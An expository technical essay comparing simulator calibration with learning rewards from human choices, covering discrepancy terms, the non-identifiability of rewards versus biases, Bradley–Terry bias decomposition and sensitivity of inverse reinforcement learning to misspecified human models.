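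Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, a worked example from a course for nuclear physicists, shows the same pattern. A ball falls from a 60-metre tower, and the data record its height, velocity and acceleration during the first second. A standard Gaussian process discrepancy gives good predictions for the times covered by the data, but a robust estimate of gravitational acceleration requires a better-informed prior, with assumptions about the error that vary during the fall. Schenk and Romero had no such information when they analysed the falling leaf.

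Constraints on δ also help with extrapolation, but the analyst has to know more. The slopes at 0.5 and 1.5 limit the discrepancy within the measured range but leave its size at 6 largely unknown. O'Hagan calls good prior knowledge of δ outside the range of the data "seriously challenging" to obtain. Analysts also calibrate because they know too little about θ, so the prior information usually has to be about δ, the part nobody managed to model. In the machine example, the researchers specified the friction themselves, so they knew their constraints were true. An engineer with a real simulator may be equally sure about its errors but wrong, and the estimate will then be biased again.

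### Which value the estimate approaches

If the data do not determine θ, any single best estimate must depend on some other criterion. Tuo and Wu worked out this criterion for a simplified version of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. They assumed that the analyst can run the simulator as often as needed, that the measurements contain no noise, and that the kernel Φ for the discrepancy is known except for its overall size. They also used maximum likelihood instead of the Bayesian posterior.

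For any candidate θ, let d be the list of gaps ζ(x) − η(x, θ) at the measured inputs, and let Φ also stand for the matrix of kernel values between those inputs. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that minimises

dᵀ Φ⁻¹ d

Tuo and Wu proved that as measurements fill the region of interest, this estimate converges to the θ that minimises the kernel norm of the gap ζ − η(·, θ). They call this limit θ′. The theorem requires the gap to be sufficiently smooth relative to the kernel and the minimiser to be unique.

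A kernel norm measures how implausible a function is under the Gaussian process. To see how it differs from ordinary size, split a discrepancy into the kernel's basic shapes, which are smooth at first and then oscillate faster and faster. If the i-th shape appears with coefficient cᵢ, then

ordinary squared size = Σ cᵢ², squared kernel norm = Σ cᵢ² / μᵢ

where the positive numbers μᵢ fall towards zero. In Tuo and Wu's example, with inputs between −1 and 1 and the kernel exp(−d²), μ₁ is 1.546 and μ₂ is 0.398. One unit of the first shape therefore adds 0.65 to the squared kernel norm and one unit of the second adds 2.5. For rapid oscillations the cost grows without limit, so even a tiny ripple can have an enormous kernel norm.

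They used this to construct a case where the method picks the wrong simulator. The calibration parameter has three possible values, each of which amounts to a different program. The errors of the first two programs have the kernel's first two basic shapes and an ordinary size of √20, about 4.5. The third program's error is sin 2πx, with a size of 1. With 11 evenly spaced measurements, the criterion dᵀΦ⁻¹d was 12.6 for the first program, 57.9 for the second and 17,979 for the third. Maximum likelihood therefore selected the first program, although the third program's predictions were closer to reality at every input.

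Estimating the kernel's lengthscale from the data did not solve the problem. Tuo and Wu repeated the calculation with kernels exp(−φd²) for φ between 1 and 6, and maximum likelihood again selected the first program. Fixing φ above about 4, which assumes a more rapidly varying discrepancy, did rank the programs correctly. They proved that the estimate converges to the best-predicting θ if φ grows at a suitable rate as measurements accumulate, but the theorem does not specify which φ to use for a given number of measurements.

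The friction example shows a milder form of the same effect. For the kernel exp(−|s − t|/ℓ), where s and t are two efforts, the squared kernel norm of a discrepancy on the range 0 to 4 has an explicit formula:

½[δ(0)² + δ(4)²] + ½ ∫ [ ℓ·δ′(x)² + δ(x)²/ℓ ] dx

This kernel is rougher than the theorem allows, but the same convergence holds here because the simulator is linear in β. Minimising the formula gives an efficiency of 0.554 for a lengthscale of ℓ = 1 and 0.543 for ℓ = 10, because a longer lengthscale puts more weight on the slope of the discrepancy. The true efficiency is 0.65, and the one with the smallest average squared error over this range is 0.566. So two analysts with unlimited noiseless data who differ only in lengthscale will converge to different efficiencies, and neither will match the true efficiency or the one with the smallest average squared error.

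The theorem leaves out two features of the method that people actually use, a prior for θ and measurement noise. Tuo and Wu's rough calculations suggest that adding the prior would not change the limit, as long as the prior allows θ′. Noise matters more, because with it the maximum likelihood estimate may not converge at all. *General Bayesian L^2 calibration of mathematical models* (Overstall and McGree, 2022) examines the full Bayesian version with noise. The posterior then concerns the parameters that bring the assumed distribution of the data as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the true one. The assumed distribution includes the covariance of δ, so the prior for δ helps define what the analyst is estimating.

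### Making the best-predicting value the target

Tuo and Wu responded by changing the target. They defined the L₂ projection as

θ* = the θ that minimises ∫ [ ζ(x) − η(x, θ) ]² dx

with the integral taken over the region of interest. If someone will use the simulator at an input drawn uniformly from that region, θ* gives the smallest expected squared error. Unlike the "true" θ in Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation, θ* follows from ζ and η alone, so data that determine ζ over the region also determine θ*, provided there is only one minimum.

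To estimate it, the analyst first fits a smooth curve to the measurements without using the simulator, then chooses the θ that brings the simulator closest to this curve. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models*, showed that this works with noisy data. Under suitable conditions, the error in θ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as in ordinary parametric statistics, even though the smooth curve converges more slowly. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between the simulator and the measurements, converges to the same θ when the measured inputs are spread uniformly. It's easier to compute but less efficient. Overstall and McGree note that the two methods have the same limiting variance only if the simulator is exact.

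The bottom row of the friction table therefore contains L₂ projections. On efforts from 0.1 to 4, θ* is 0.565, and the regression without δ estimated it correctly. The only error was interpreting that estimate as the machine's efficiency. The redefinition makes the target identifiable by no longer requiring it to be the physical parameter.

Someone who will use the simulator only over that range is better off with β = 0.565 than with the true efficiency, because the simulator's typical error there is about 0.05 units of work instead of 0.20. But θ* depends on the range as well as the machine. It is 0.605 for efforts up to 2 and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6, and weighting some inputs more heavily than others would also change it. An engineer who wants to put the efficiency into a different simulator, or to compare two machines measured over different ranges, therefore cannot treat θ*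 as a property of the machine.

Tuo and Wu also considered defining the calibration parameter as θ′, the limit of the simplified Kennedy–O'Hagan estimate. They rejected this definition because users normally care about the size of a simulator's error, not how fast it oscillates. They allowed an exception for systems where the oscillation matters, perhaps because it relates to the system's energy. Their example also illustrates a practical advantage of θ′. A smooth error of size 4.5 may be easier to learn from a few measurements than a rapid ripple of size 1, so an analyst who intends to estimate the discrepancy and correct for it can do better by starting with the program that has the larger error.

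### Consistent prediction without a consistent parameter

Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, proved that the combined prediction, simulator plus estimated discrepancy, converges to reality within the region of the measurements even where θ does not converge to anything useful. The proof starts by fixing an arbitrary θ. The gap ζ(x) − η(x, θ) is then one definite function, which the analyst knows at every measured input if there is no noise. The Gaussian process interpolates between these points, and adding the interpolated gap back to η(x, θ) gives a prediction of ζ(x) whose error is at most

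C · h^ν · ‖ ζ − η(·, θ) ‖

Here h is the largest distance from any input in the region to the nearest measurement, ν is the assumed smoothness of the kernel, and C is a constant. The last factor is a norm that, like the kernel norm, grows with the size and roughness of the gap. With ν = 2, halving h cuts the bound to a quarter. As measurements fill the region, h goes to zero and so does the bound for any θ, although a poor θ leaves a larger gap to interpolate.

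The result also holds with noisy measurements, though convergence is slower. For one control input and ν = 2, the typical error shrinks roughly as n^(−0.42), so a hundred times as much data reduces it about sevenfold. Inside the region, the predictive variance converges to the variance of the measurement noise, which no predictor can beat, so the method's error bars also eventually become accurate. The proofs assume that the simulator takes little compute to run, that the kernel belongs to the Matérn family (a standard class with adjustable smoothness), and that the gap is at least as smooth as the chosen kernel implies.

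Tuo and Wu point out that, even with calibration, these predictions converge no faster than a smooth curve fitted to the measurements without a simulator. Choosing θ well improves only the last factor in the bound, the kernel norm of the gap, which θ′ minimizes. The Kennedy–O'Hagan estimate is therefore well suited to helping the discrepancy term model the gap, even when it is a poor estimate of the physical parameter.

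With few measurements, that constant factor can matter a lot, because a good simulator leaves only a small correction to learn. With many measurements, a wrong θ and its matching δ predict the system as well as the right pair, so accurate predictions inside the region are no evidence that θ is correct. The proof does not guarantee equally good predictions outside the region, where h does not shrink however many measurements the analyst adds inside it.

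## Why behaviour cannot separate a reward from human bias by data alone

After fitting a reward, developers discard the choice model and train a language model to maximise the reward alone. Any human bias the reward absorbed becomes part of the goal, because there is no matching discrepancy term to make up for the wrong estimate. The reward therefore has to be right on its own, and even unlimited data on human behaviour cannot guarantee that.

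### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this for an observer who watches a person act, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A policy π specifies the action the person takes in every possible state of their environment. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so p(R) is what a person with planner p does if R is what they want. A perfectly rational person's planner returns the best policy for every R. Anyone else's planner also contains their biases, false beliefs and failures to think ahead.

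The observer has to find a pair (p, R) that is compatible with the person's behaviour, meaning that p(R) = π. To set aside ordinary shortages of data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Their theorem is:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

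For the proof, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, including the chosen one.

Alice, the procrastinator in Steinhardt and Evans's essay, writes her paper on the last possible day. Her behaviour is compatible with wanting to finish the paper, wanting never to finish it, or caring only about the weather. Behaviour therefore does not restrict the reward, and it restricts the planner only slightly, by excluding any that cannot produce π from some reward.

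Watching Alice in more situations doesn't separate her reward from her biases. If we knew she was perfectly rational and saw her walk through a park to a café, we could move the café to find out whether she wanted the coffee or the park. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this fails when her rationality is also unknown, because a planner can specify what she does in the new environment too.

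Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to limit this freedom by assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They found that this still leaves a serious ambiguity, because someone who maximises R on every task behaves exactly like someone who minimises −R. The observer could therefore infer a reward that favours the worst possible behaviour.

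An agent that tries to help Alice without knowing her reward can do badly, and there is a bound on how well it can protect itself. Let V(π, R) be the total reward, under R, that an agent can expect from following policy π. The agent's regret, Reg(π, R), is the amount by which this falls short of the best policy for R. Armstrong and Mindermann take the following result from Everitt and colleagues, who proved it for learners that receive a corrupted reward signal. For any policy π,

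max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever policy the agent chooses, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret possible in that environment, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Let D be that largest regret, and suppose that policy w has regret D under reward R. If the agent's policy has regret g under R, it beats w by D − g. Under −R, w beats the agent's policy by the same amount, so the agent's regret is at least D − g. The larger of g and D − g is at least D/2.

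With a single choice between two actions, for example, the largest possible regret is 2, when an agent takes an action worth −1 instead of one worth 1. An agent that always takes the same action can have this regret, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1. The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a reward producing such high regret is likely. But the theorem shows that every reward is compatible with the behaviour, so only an assumption about planners or rewards can exclude the bad ones.

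### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

Impossibility results of this type are common in learning theory, where people call them no-free-lunch theorems. They seldom matter in practice, because a learner that prefers simple hypotheses will ignore the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that a preference for simplicity does not exclude a planner that returns the same behaviour for every reward, although such a planner looks absurd.

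They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They then construct three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour but don't describe the person in any useful way:

- The indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. Alice wants nothing, and would behave as she does whatever she wanted.
- The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does in each state and 0 for anything else. Alice wants to put the paper off on every day that she puts it off, and wants to write it on the day that she writes it.
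- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function. Alice dislikes everything she does and does it for that reason.

An agent that maximised the first reward would have no reason to do anything. The second would make it keep Alice's behaviour exactly as it is, and the third would make it prefer almost any change.

All three pairs are short because they need little more than π itself. Applying p to R in the simplest pair (p, R) compatible with the behaviour gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If the extra instructions take at most c bits, no degenerate pair is more than c bits longer than (p, R). Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if these conversions, and the conversion of (p, R) into its negative, never add more than c bits. They prove that the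 degenerate pairs are among the simplest in such languages.

That proof relies heavily on the definition, so the result depends on whether ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are because, for example, the greedy planner needs only a loop over the available actions and a comparison. But they acknowledge that complexity depends on the language, and that one could design a language in which the program "0" produces Alice's true planner and reward while every other pair takes millions of symbols. There is no accepted criterion for which languages are reasonable.

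They prove a similar result for the sign-flipped pair. Define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so if Alice's true planner and reward fit her behaviour, their negatives do too. In a c-reasonable language, the two pairs differ in complexity by at most c bits. This is a looser tie than it sounds, because a simplicity prior usually halves the probability for each extra bit, and ten bits then make a factor of about a thousand. But the proposition doesn't determine which pair is shorter. That could depend on something as irrelevant as whether the language has a built-in command for finding a maximum or for finding a minimum.

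A poker example shows that opposite rewards can both make the same action look sensible. A player holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house that loses only if her opponent has the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to have both tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two rewards are exact negatives in this hand. To decide between them, we could examine how she reached her decision. We could also watch her when she knows his cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that we interpret such observations using assumptions we already hold about people.

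Armstrong and Mindermann's third claim is a conjecture. The propositions show that the degenerate pairs have close to minimal complexity, but not that the true pair is more complex. They argue that it is more complex because a correct planner must contain so much detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, though the digits were irrelevant. A planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so even full knowledge of the behaviour leaves many details of the planner open. Centuries of work on rationality have also produced no simple method for getting from behaviour to a planner and a reward.

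These arguments establish that the true pair is complicated, but Alice's behaviour is complicated too, and the conjecture concerns the difference in complexity between them. If her behaviour comes from a reward and a planner in her head, the shortest program for it may specify both and run the planner on the reward. The true pair would then be as simple as any other, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Arguments like those for the conjecture would also count against using simplicity in physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that happens. The parallel is imperfect, since a physicist who can predict every experiment has most of what a theory is for, whereas an agent that can predict Alice perfectly may still not know how to help her. The conjecture remains open, but the result about the sign-flipped pair does not depend on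 it.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent planner still scores as simple because it only has to run π. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs also score as simple, provided that planners can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity admits the pair with zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity admits the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it can still admit a planner that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest.

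### The same freedom with a different prior

So far the argument closely follows calibration. O'Hagan could take any θ and choose a discrepancy that closed the gap between the simulator and reality, and Armstrong and Mindermann can take any R and choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour. The first difference is that the discrepancy δ(x) depends only on the control input, so the corrected model η(x, θ) + δ(x) still changes with θ exactly as the simulator's output does. If the contact resistance in a weld rose, the corrected model would predict the same change in nugget size as the uncorrected one.

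A planner takes the reward as its input, and can ignore it or do the opposite of what the reward favours. Under the indifferent planner, which ignores the reward, Alice would act the same way whatever she wanted. Plumlee's discrepancy is closer to a planner because it may vary with θ. If nothing restricted how it varied, it could also cancel the simulator's response to θ entirely.

The usual priors also have very different effects. The friction machine has its own degenerate solution, in which the efficiency is zero and the discrepancy accounts for all the work. This solution is even shorter to write down than the true one, because the discrepancy is then just the machine's real output, with no straight line to subtract. A Gaussian process prior nevertheless counts heavily against it. For the kernel exp(−|s − t|) and efforts from 0 to 4, the discrepancy that each efficiency requires has the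 following squared kernel norm:

| Assumed efficiency | Squared kernel norm of the discrepancy |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 0.65 (true) | 0.20 |
| 0 | 6.4 |
| −0.65 | 30 |

The prior therefore selects a single efficiency, as Tuo and Wu's theorem describes in general. That value is wrong by about 0.1, but the prior makes zero and negative efficiencies far less plausible. Smoothness alone doesn't explain this, since the discrepancies in the last two rows are also smooth. Their norms are large because the discrepancies themselves are large, and a prior centred on zero includes the assumption that the simulator is roughly right. Kolmogorov complexity includes no such assumption about people, because a planner can be very short without being close to rational.

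The biased estimates in the calibration examples therefore tend to stay near the true values. Even the worst, the cooling parameter that O'Hagan estimated from early data, was more than a third of its true value. No theorem guarantees that a biased θ will be close, but all of these estimates had the right sign. The sign matters for a reward because an agent that maximises a reward with the wrong sign will look for the worst outcomes.

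Reward learning can get similar protection by assuming that people are roughly rational. The Bradley–Terry model does this by making the better answer the more likely choice. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data, with mixed results. To get past the theorem, they had to assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the true reward for some of the tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a mistake and cannot be learned from observing behaviour. But even a generally sensible rater can have a bias that reverses a ranking, and comparisons of answers may not reveal it.

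### Three answers and two opposite rankings

Suppose many raters compare three answers to one prompt. The log-odds are 1.0 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1.5 for A over C, which means that 73, 62 and 82 per cent of raters choose the first answer of each pair. Two explanations fit all three figures exactly:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation: reward, with no bias | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
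| Second explanation: reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second explanation: bonus for length | 1.5 | 0 | −1 |

In the second explanation, raters favour length, and A is long while C is short. Adding the length bonus to the reward again gives 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so the log-odds are the same, but the rewards now rank C first and A last. More raters would make the percentages more precise, but both explanations would still fit them.

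A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry model will get the first row. Suppose the second explanation is true, and the reference policy gives the three answers equally often. With a penalty weight τ of 0.5, the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward gives A 84 per cent of the time and C 4 per cent, and the average true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.10.

A developer could ask raters to compare an answer with a padded version of itself. This would show how much length affects their choices, but not whether that effect is a bias. Some readers may want the longer answer because it is easier to follow. To subtract the effect of length from the reward, the developer has to assume that length has no value of its own.

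Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a general version. In his model each pair of answers has its own reliability β, which reflects how much attention raters give to the difference, and its own additive bias. Choose any rewards at all, and any reliabilities that are not negative. The bias

δ(A, B) = observed log-odds − β[ r(A) − r(B) ]

then reproduces the data. O'Hagan constructed δ for a simulator in the same way.

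Xing also considers the case with no additive bias but with reliability that still varies from pair to pair. The data then fit any rewards that rank each compared pair as the majority does, so they do not determine the size of the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 would fit the three answers as well as 1.5, 0.5 and 0, but 0, 0.5 and 1 would not, because they reverse the order. An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw which few raters notice.

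### Which biases show up as misfit

If the log-odds for A over C are 0.9 instead of 1.5, no assignment of rewards can fit all three comparisons exactly. The comparisons of A with B and of B with C imply a gap of 1.5 between A and C, which is 0.6 more than the direct comparison gives. Least squares spreads this 0.6 evenly over the three comparisons and gives rewards of 1.1, 0.3 and 0 for A, B and C. Maximum likelihood gives almost the same rewards, under which 69 per cent of raters would choose A over B, 58 per cent B over C and 75 per cent A over C, instead of the observed 73, 62 and 71.

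In general, a reward fits the log-odds exactly if and only if they sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. If a reward fits, each answer's reward enters the sum around a loop once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero. Xing also proves the converse. If every loop sums to zero, we can set one answer's reward to 0 and define any other answer's reward as the sum of the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the first answer. All chains give the same sum, because two chains with different sums would form a loop with a nonzero sum.

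Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye showed that any set of pairwise preferences divides into two parts, in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). One part is a difference of scores, and the other consists of preferences that circulate around loops. Applied to bias, this gives

δ(A, B) = b(A) − b(B) + κ(A, B)

where b is a score for each answer and κ is the cyclic part. When all pairs count equally, κ sums to zero over each answer's comparisons. A flexible reward model fitted to r(A) − r(B) + δ(A, B), with β = 1, returns approximately r + b. It absorbs the score part of the bias completely, and only κ remains as misfit. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives a similar decomposition for answers represented as vectors, and uses it to build a model with a separate term for each part.

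A bonus for confident wording, for a familiar format or for agreeing with the rater is a pure difference of scores, like the bonus for length, as long as its size depends only on the answer. These biases leave no misfit, however large they are. Cyclic preferences arise when the basis for comparison changes from pair to pair, for instance if raters judge A against B on accuracy and B against C on style. Jiang and colleagues point out that such cycles need not be mistakes, since one person may use several criteria, or a majority may combine people with different priorities. They use the size of the cyclic part to measure how far one can trust a single ranking. A small cyclic part indicates that one ranking describes the choices well, but raters who all favour long answers would also produce a small cyclic part.

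How much bias can show up depends on which pairs people compare. If people compare every pair of n answers, there are n(n − 1)/2 log-odds, and rewards can fit n − 1 dimensions of them. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes the subspace that rewards can fit and the one they can't for this complete design. Three answers leave one dimension out of three for misfit, and ten answers leave 36 out of 45. But if raters see only two answers for each prompt, the comparisons form no loops, and a fully flexible reward can fit any bias that depends only on the two answers. A neural reward model is less flexible because it scores every prompt with the same weights, so it may still leave some misfit. Even where loops exist, small cycles take a lot of data to detect. For the leftover of 0.6 to reach twice its standard error, each of the three pairs would need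 about 160 independent ratings.

Xing tested for a cyclic part in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. Each model had one score for all its answers. He removed ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes and kept the largest connected group of models, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2 per cent of the squared size of the log-odds. If one score per model fully explained the votes apart from sampling noise, that noise would produce 2.5 per cent on average. A simulation under this assumption gave a probability of 0.008 for a value of at least 4.2 per cent.

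The cycles were therefore probably real but small. After a rough correction for noise, the best scores lost only about 0.0013 bits per comparison. The result also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, with the probability rising to 0.06. The votes pool many prompts and visitors, so the cycles could come from the pooling rather than from anyone's bias.

Scores can fit 31 of the 74 dimensions in these data. A bias that varied independently from pair to pair would leave roughly half or more of its squared size in the cyclic part. The cyclic part is small, which suggests that such biases are small here. A general preference for the style of particular models could be large without affecting the test.

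Position bias is an exception to the split, because it depends on the order of the answers as well as on the answers themselves. Showing each pair in both orders reveals it. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A are 1.3 when A comes first, and the log-odds of choosing B are −0.7 when B comes first. The bonus for coming first is half the sum of these, 0.3, and the preference for A is half their difference, 1.0. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) separates position bias from both the scores and the cycles.

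A cyclic bias can distort the fitted ranking even when it shows up as misfit. In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and raters pay much more attention to the difference between B and C than to the other two differences. With one choice of his parameters, 60 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C and 88 per cent prefer B to C. Each majority prefers the option with the higher true reward, but the log-odds around the loop do not sum to zero. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, because the large majority for B over C pushes B above A. A developer who looked only at the fitted ranking would choose B, though checking the fit could reveal that something was wrong.

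### Why a simulator with few parameters leaves more of its error visible

The simulator of the friction machine has a single parameter, so it can absorb only errors proportional to effort. Replacing the true efficiency with the best-fitting one removes about three quarters of the typical error for efforts up to 4, because much of the friction looks like a lower efficiency. The remaining error is curvature, which a straight line cannot fit, and an engineer with enough measurements will see it. By contrast, the linear reward that Liu and colleagues describe has thousands of weights, and it absorbs any bias that is a weighted sum of the same features. Such biases probably include an approximate bonus for length.

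A more rigid reward would expose more of the bias in the three-answer example. Suppose the length explanation is true, and the developer assumes that reward is proportional to an accuracy score of 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C, which leaves one unknown weight. Fitting it by least squares to the original log-odds of 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5 gives a weight of −1.5 and predictions of 0.75, 0.75 and 1.5. The first two predictions are off by 0.25, whereas a free reward fitted all three log-odds exactly.

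The negative weight is a second warning to the developer, because it implies that accuracy makes an answer worse. If the weight were required to be at least zero, fitting would set it to zero, and the model would predict an even split for every pair. The developer cannot tell from either warning that length is the cause, since both could also appear if raters had good reasons to value something besides accuracy. A reward with so few parameters would misrepresent those reasons too.

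## What a wrong model of human choice costs, and which remedies transfer

Assuming that people are roughly rational rules out the worst explanations of their behaviour, but the choice model will still be wrong in its details. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be error-free. A developer therefore needs to know how much a given error in the choice model changes the learned reward, and whether the methods that help with simulator error can reduce that effect.

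### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let f be the choice model that a learning algorithm assumes and g the planner that the person really has. If the person's reward is R*, the algorithm observes the behaviour g(R*) and returns some reward R_h for which

f(R_h) = g(R*)

They call f robust to g if every such R_h is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. The weaker of their two standards of equivalence requires R_h and R* to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires both rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

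For sequences of actions, researchers often assume Boltzmann rationality, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. Under this model, a person in state s takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the most reward the person can get after taking a. Skalse and Abate proved that this model meets the weaker standard exactly when the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

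Suppose options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and a person picks them 60, 15 and 25 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives A a value 0.88 higher than C, and C a value 0.51 higher than B. The order of B and C is wrong, but an agent that can always choose A still makes the best choice. A language model trained with a penalty for leaving its reference policy would do worse than with the true values, because its policy depends on all the differences in value. Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error, since under it every mistake counts as something the person wanted.

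The definition also requires that f can reproduce whatever g produces. Xing's inattentive raters fail this condition, which is why the fitted ranking put the second-best answer first even though most raters chose the better answer in every pair. So for comparisons, a correct majority on every pair doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

The Boltzmann model also fails if the algorithm assumes the wrong discount factor, the number by which each step of delay multiplies a reward. Suppose the algorithm assumes 0.98 and the person's real factor is 0.99. Now add to a reward function a reward of 980 for entering a corridor and one of −1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.98, the two rewards cancel, since 0.98 × 1,000 = 980. They don't change the behaviour the algorithm predicts, so the algorithm cannot use the data to rule them out. At 0.99, each crossing gives a net reward of −10, and larger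 rewards or rewards with the signs reversed would fit the data equally well.

In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a similar reward. They tested this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between reward functions that ignores differences irrelevant to the ranking of policies. The distance is 0 for two rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for two that rank them in opposite orders. A reward that ranks some policies above others is 0.5 away from one that ranks them all equally. They proved that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the learned reward and the true one. The same holds for errors about how actions change the environment.

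Small errors in the predicted behaviour are no safer. Skalse and Abate showed that for any continuous choice model, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small error in the action probabilities rules out any guarantee that the distance between the learned and true rewards is below 1, the maximum. For example, a reward gap of 0.01 implies that 50.25 per cent of raters choose A, and a gap of −0.01 implies 49.75 per cent, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the learned preference. If the true gap is that small, acting on the reversed preference loses almost no reward, but the distance is still 1 because the metric rescales rewards before comparing them.

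### When a better choice model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with different measures. They measure the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters θ, and the choice model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's.

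The first result is negative and applies to continuous actions. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a planner that is arbitrarily close to the model, in every state and for every reward, but makes the inferred reward badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards, even though this planner makes each observed action the most probable.

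Hong and colleagues give an example with a single choice of a number a between 0 and 1, with reward a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). A θ near 0 favours small numbers and a θ near 1 favours large ones. The person follows the Boltzmann model, except that when θ is below 0.001 they are a billion times more likely to pick numbers in a tiny window around one value. If the window is at 0.9 and is 10⁻¹² wide, a learner who observes 0.9 will infer a θ near 1, although this choice is far more probable if θ is near 0. The divergence is only about 0.013, because even this person picks a number in the window less than once in a thousand choices. The error is large only because the dataset consists of that rare choice, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

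Their positive result assumes that a unique reward fits the data best and that the log-probability of each choice is strongly concave in θ. This means that it curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c, where c is positive. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where the divergence is an average over the states that the person visits, at the true reward. The bound is linear for the squared error, so halving the error itself takes a quarter of the divergence.

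Among the raters who disliked the advice to check a recent source, bias reduced the log-odds from the true reward gap of 1.5 to 0.8, a divergence of 0.047. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature at gap d is F(d)(1 − F(d)), which has a lower bound c of 0.149 for gaps between 0.8 and 1.5. The error can therefore be at most √(2 × 0.047/0.149), or 0.80, and the actual error of 0.7 is within that bound. If gaps of up to 3 are possible, c falls to 0.045 and the bound rises to 1.45. If the gaps have no limit, no positive c exists, so this method cannot bound the error.

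The bound implies that work on better choice models is worthwhile, but a developer cannot use it to check a particular reward. Computing the divergence requires the true reward, which the developer is trying to find.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the model's is γ, the divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

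where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. For five actions, rewards up to 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, this is 500. By comparison, a model that gives a 1 per cent chance to an action that the person always takes has a divergence of 4.6. The formula is a valid bound, but it's too loose to reassure anyone in such a case.

Their experiments were more encouraging. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more, and the learner had to infer the goal's reward. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. In both cases, small divergences between the learner's model and the person led to small reward errors, which grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

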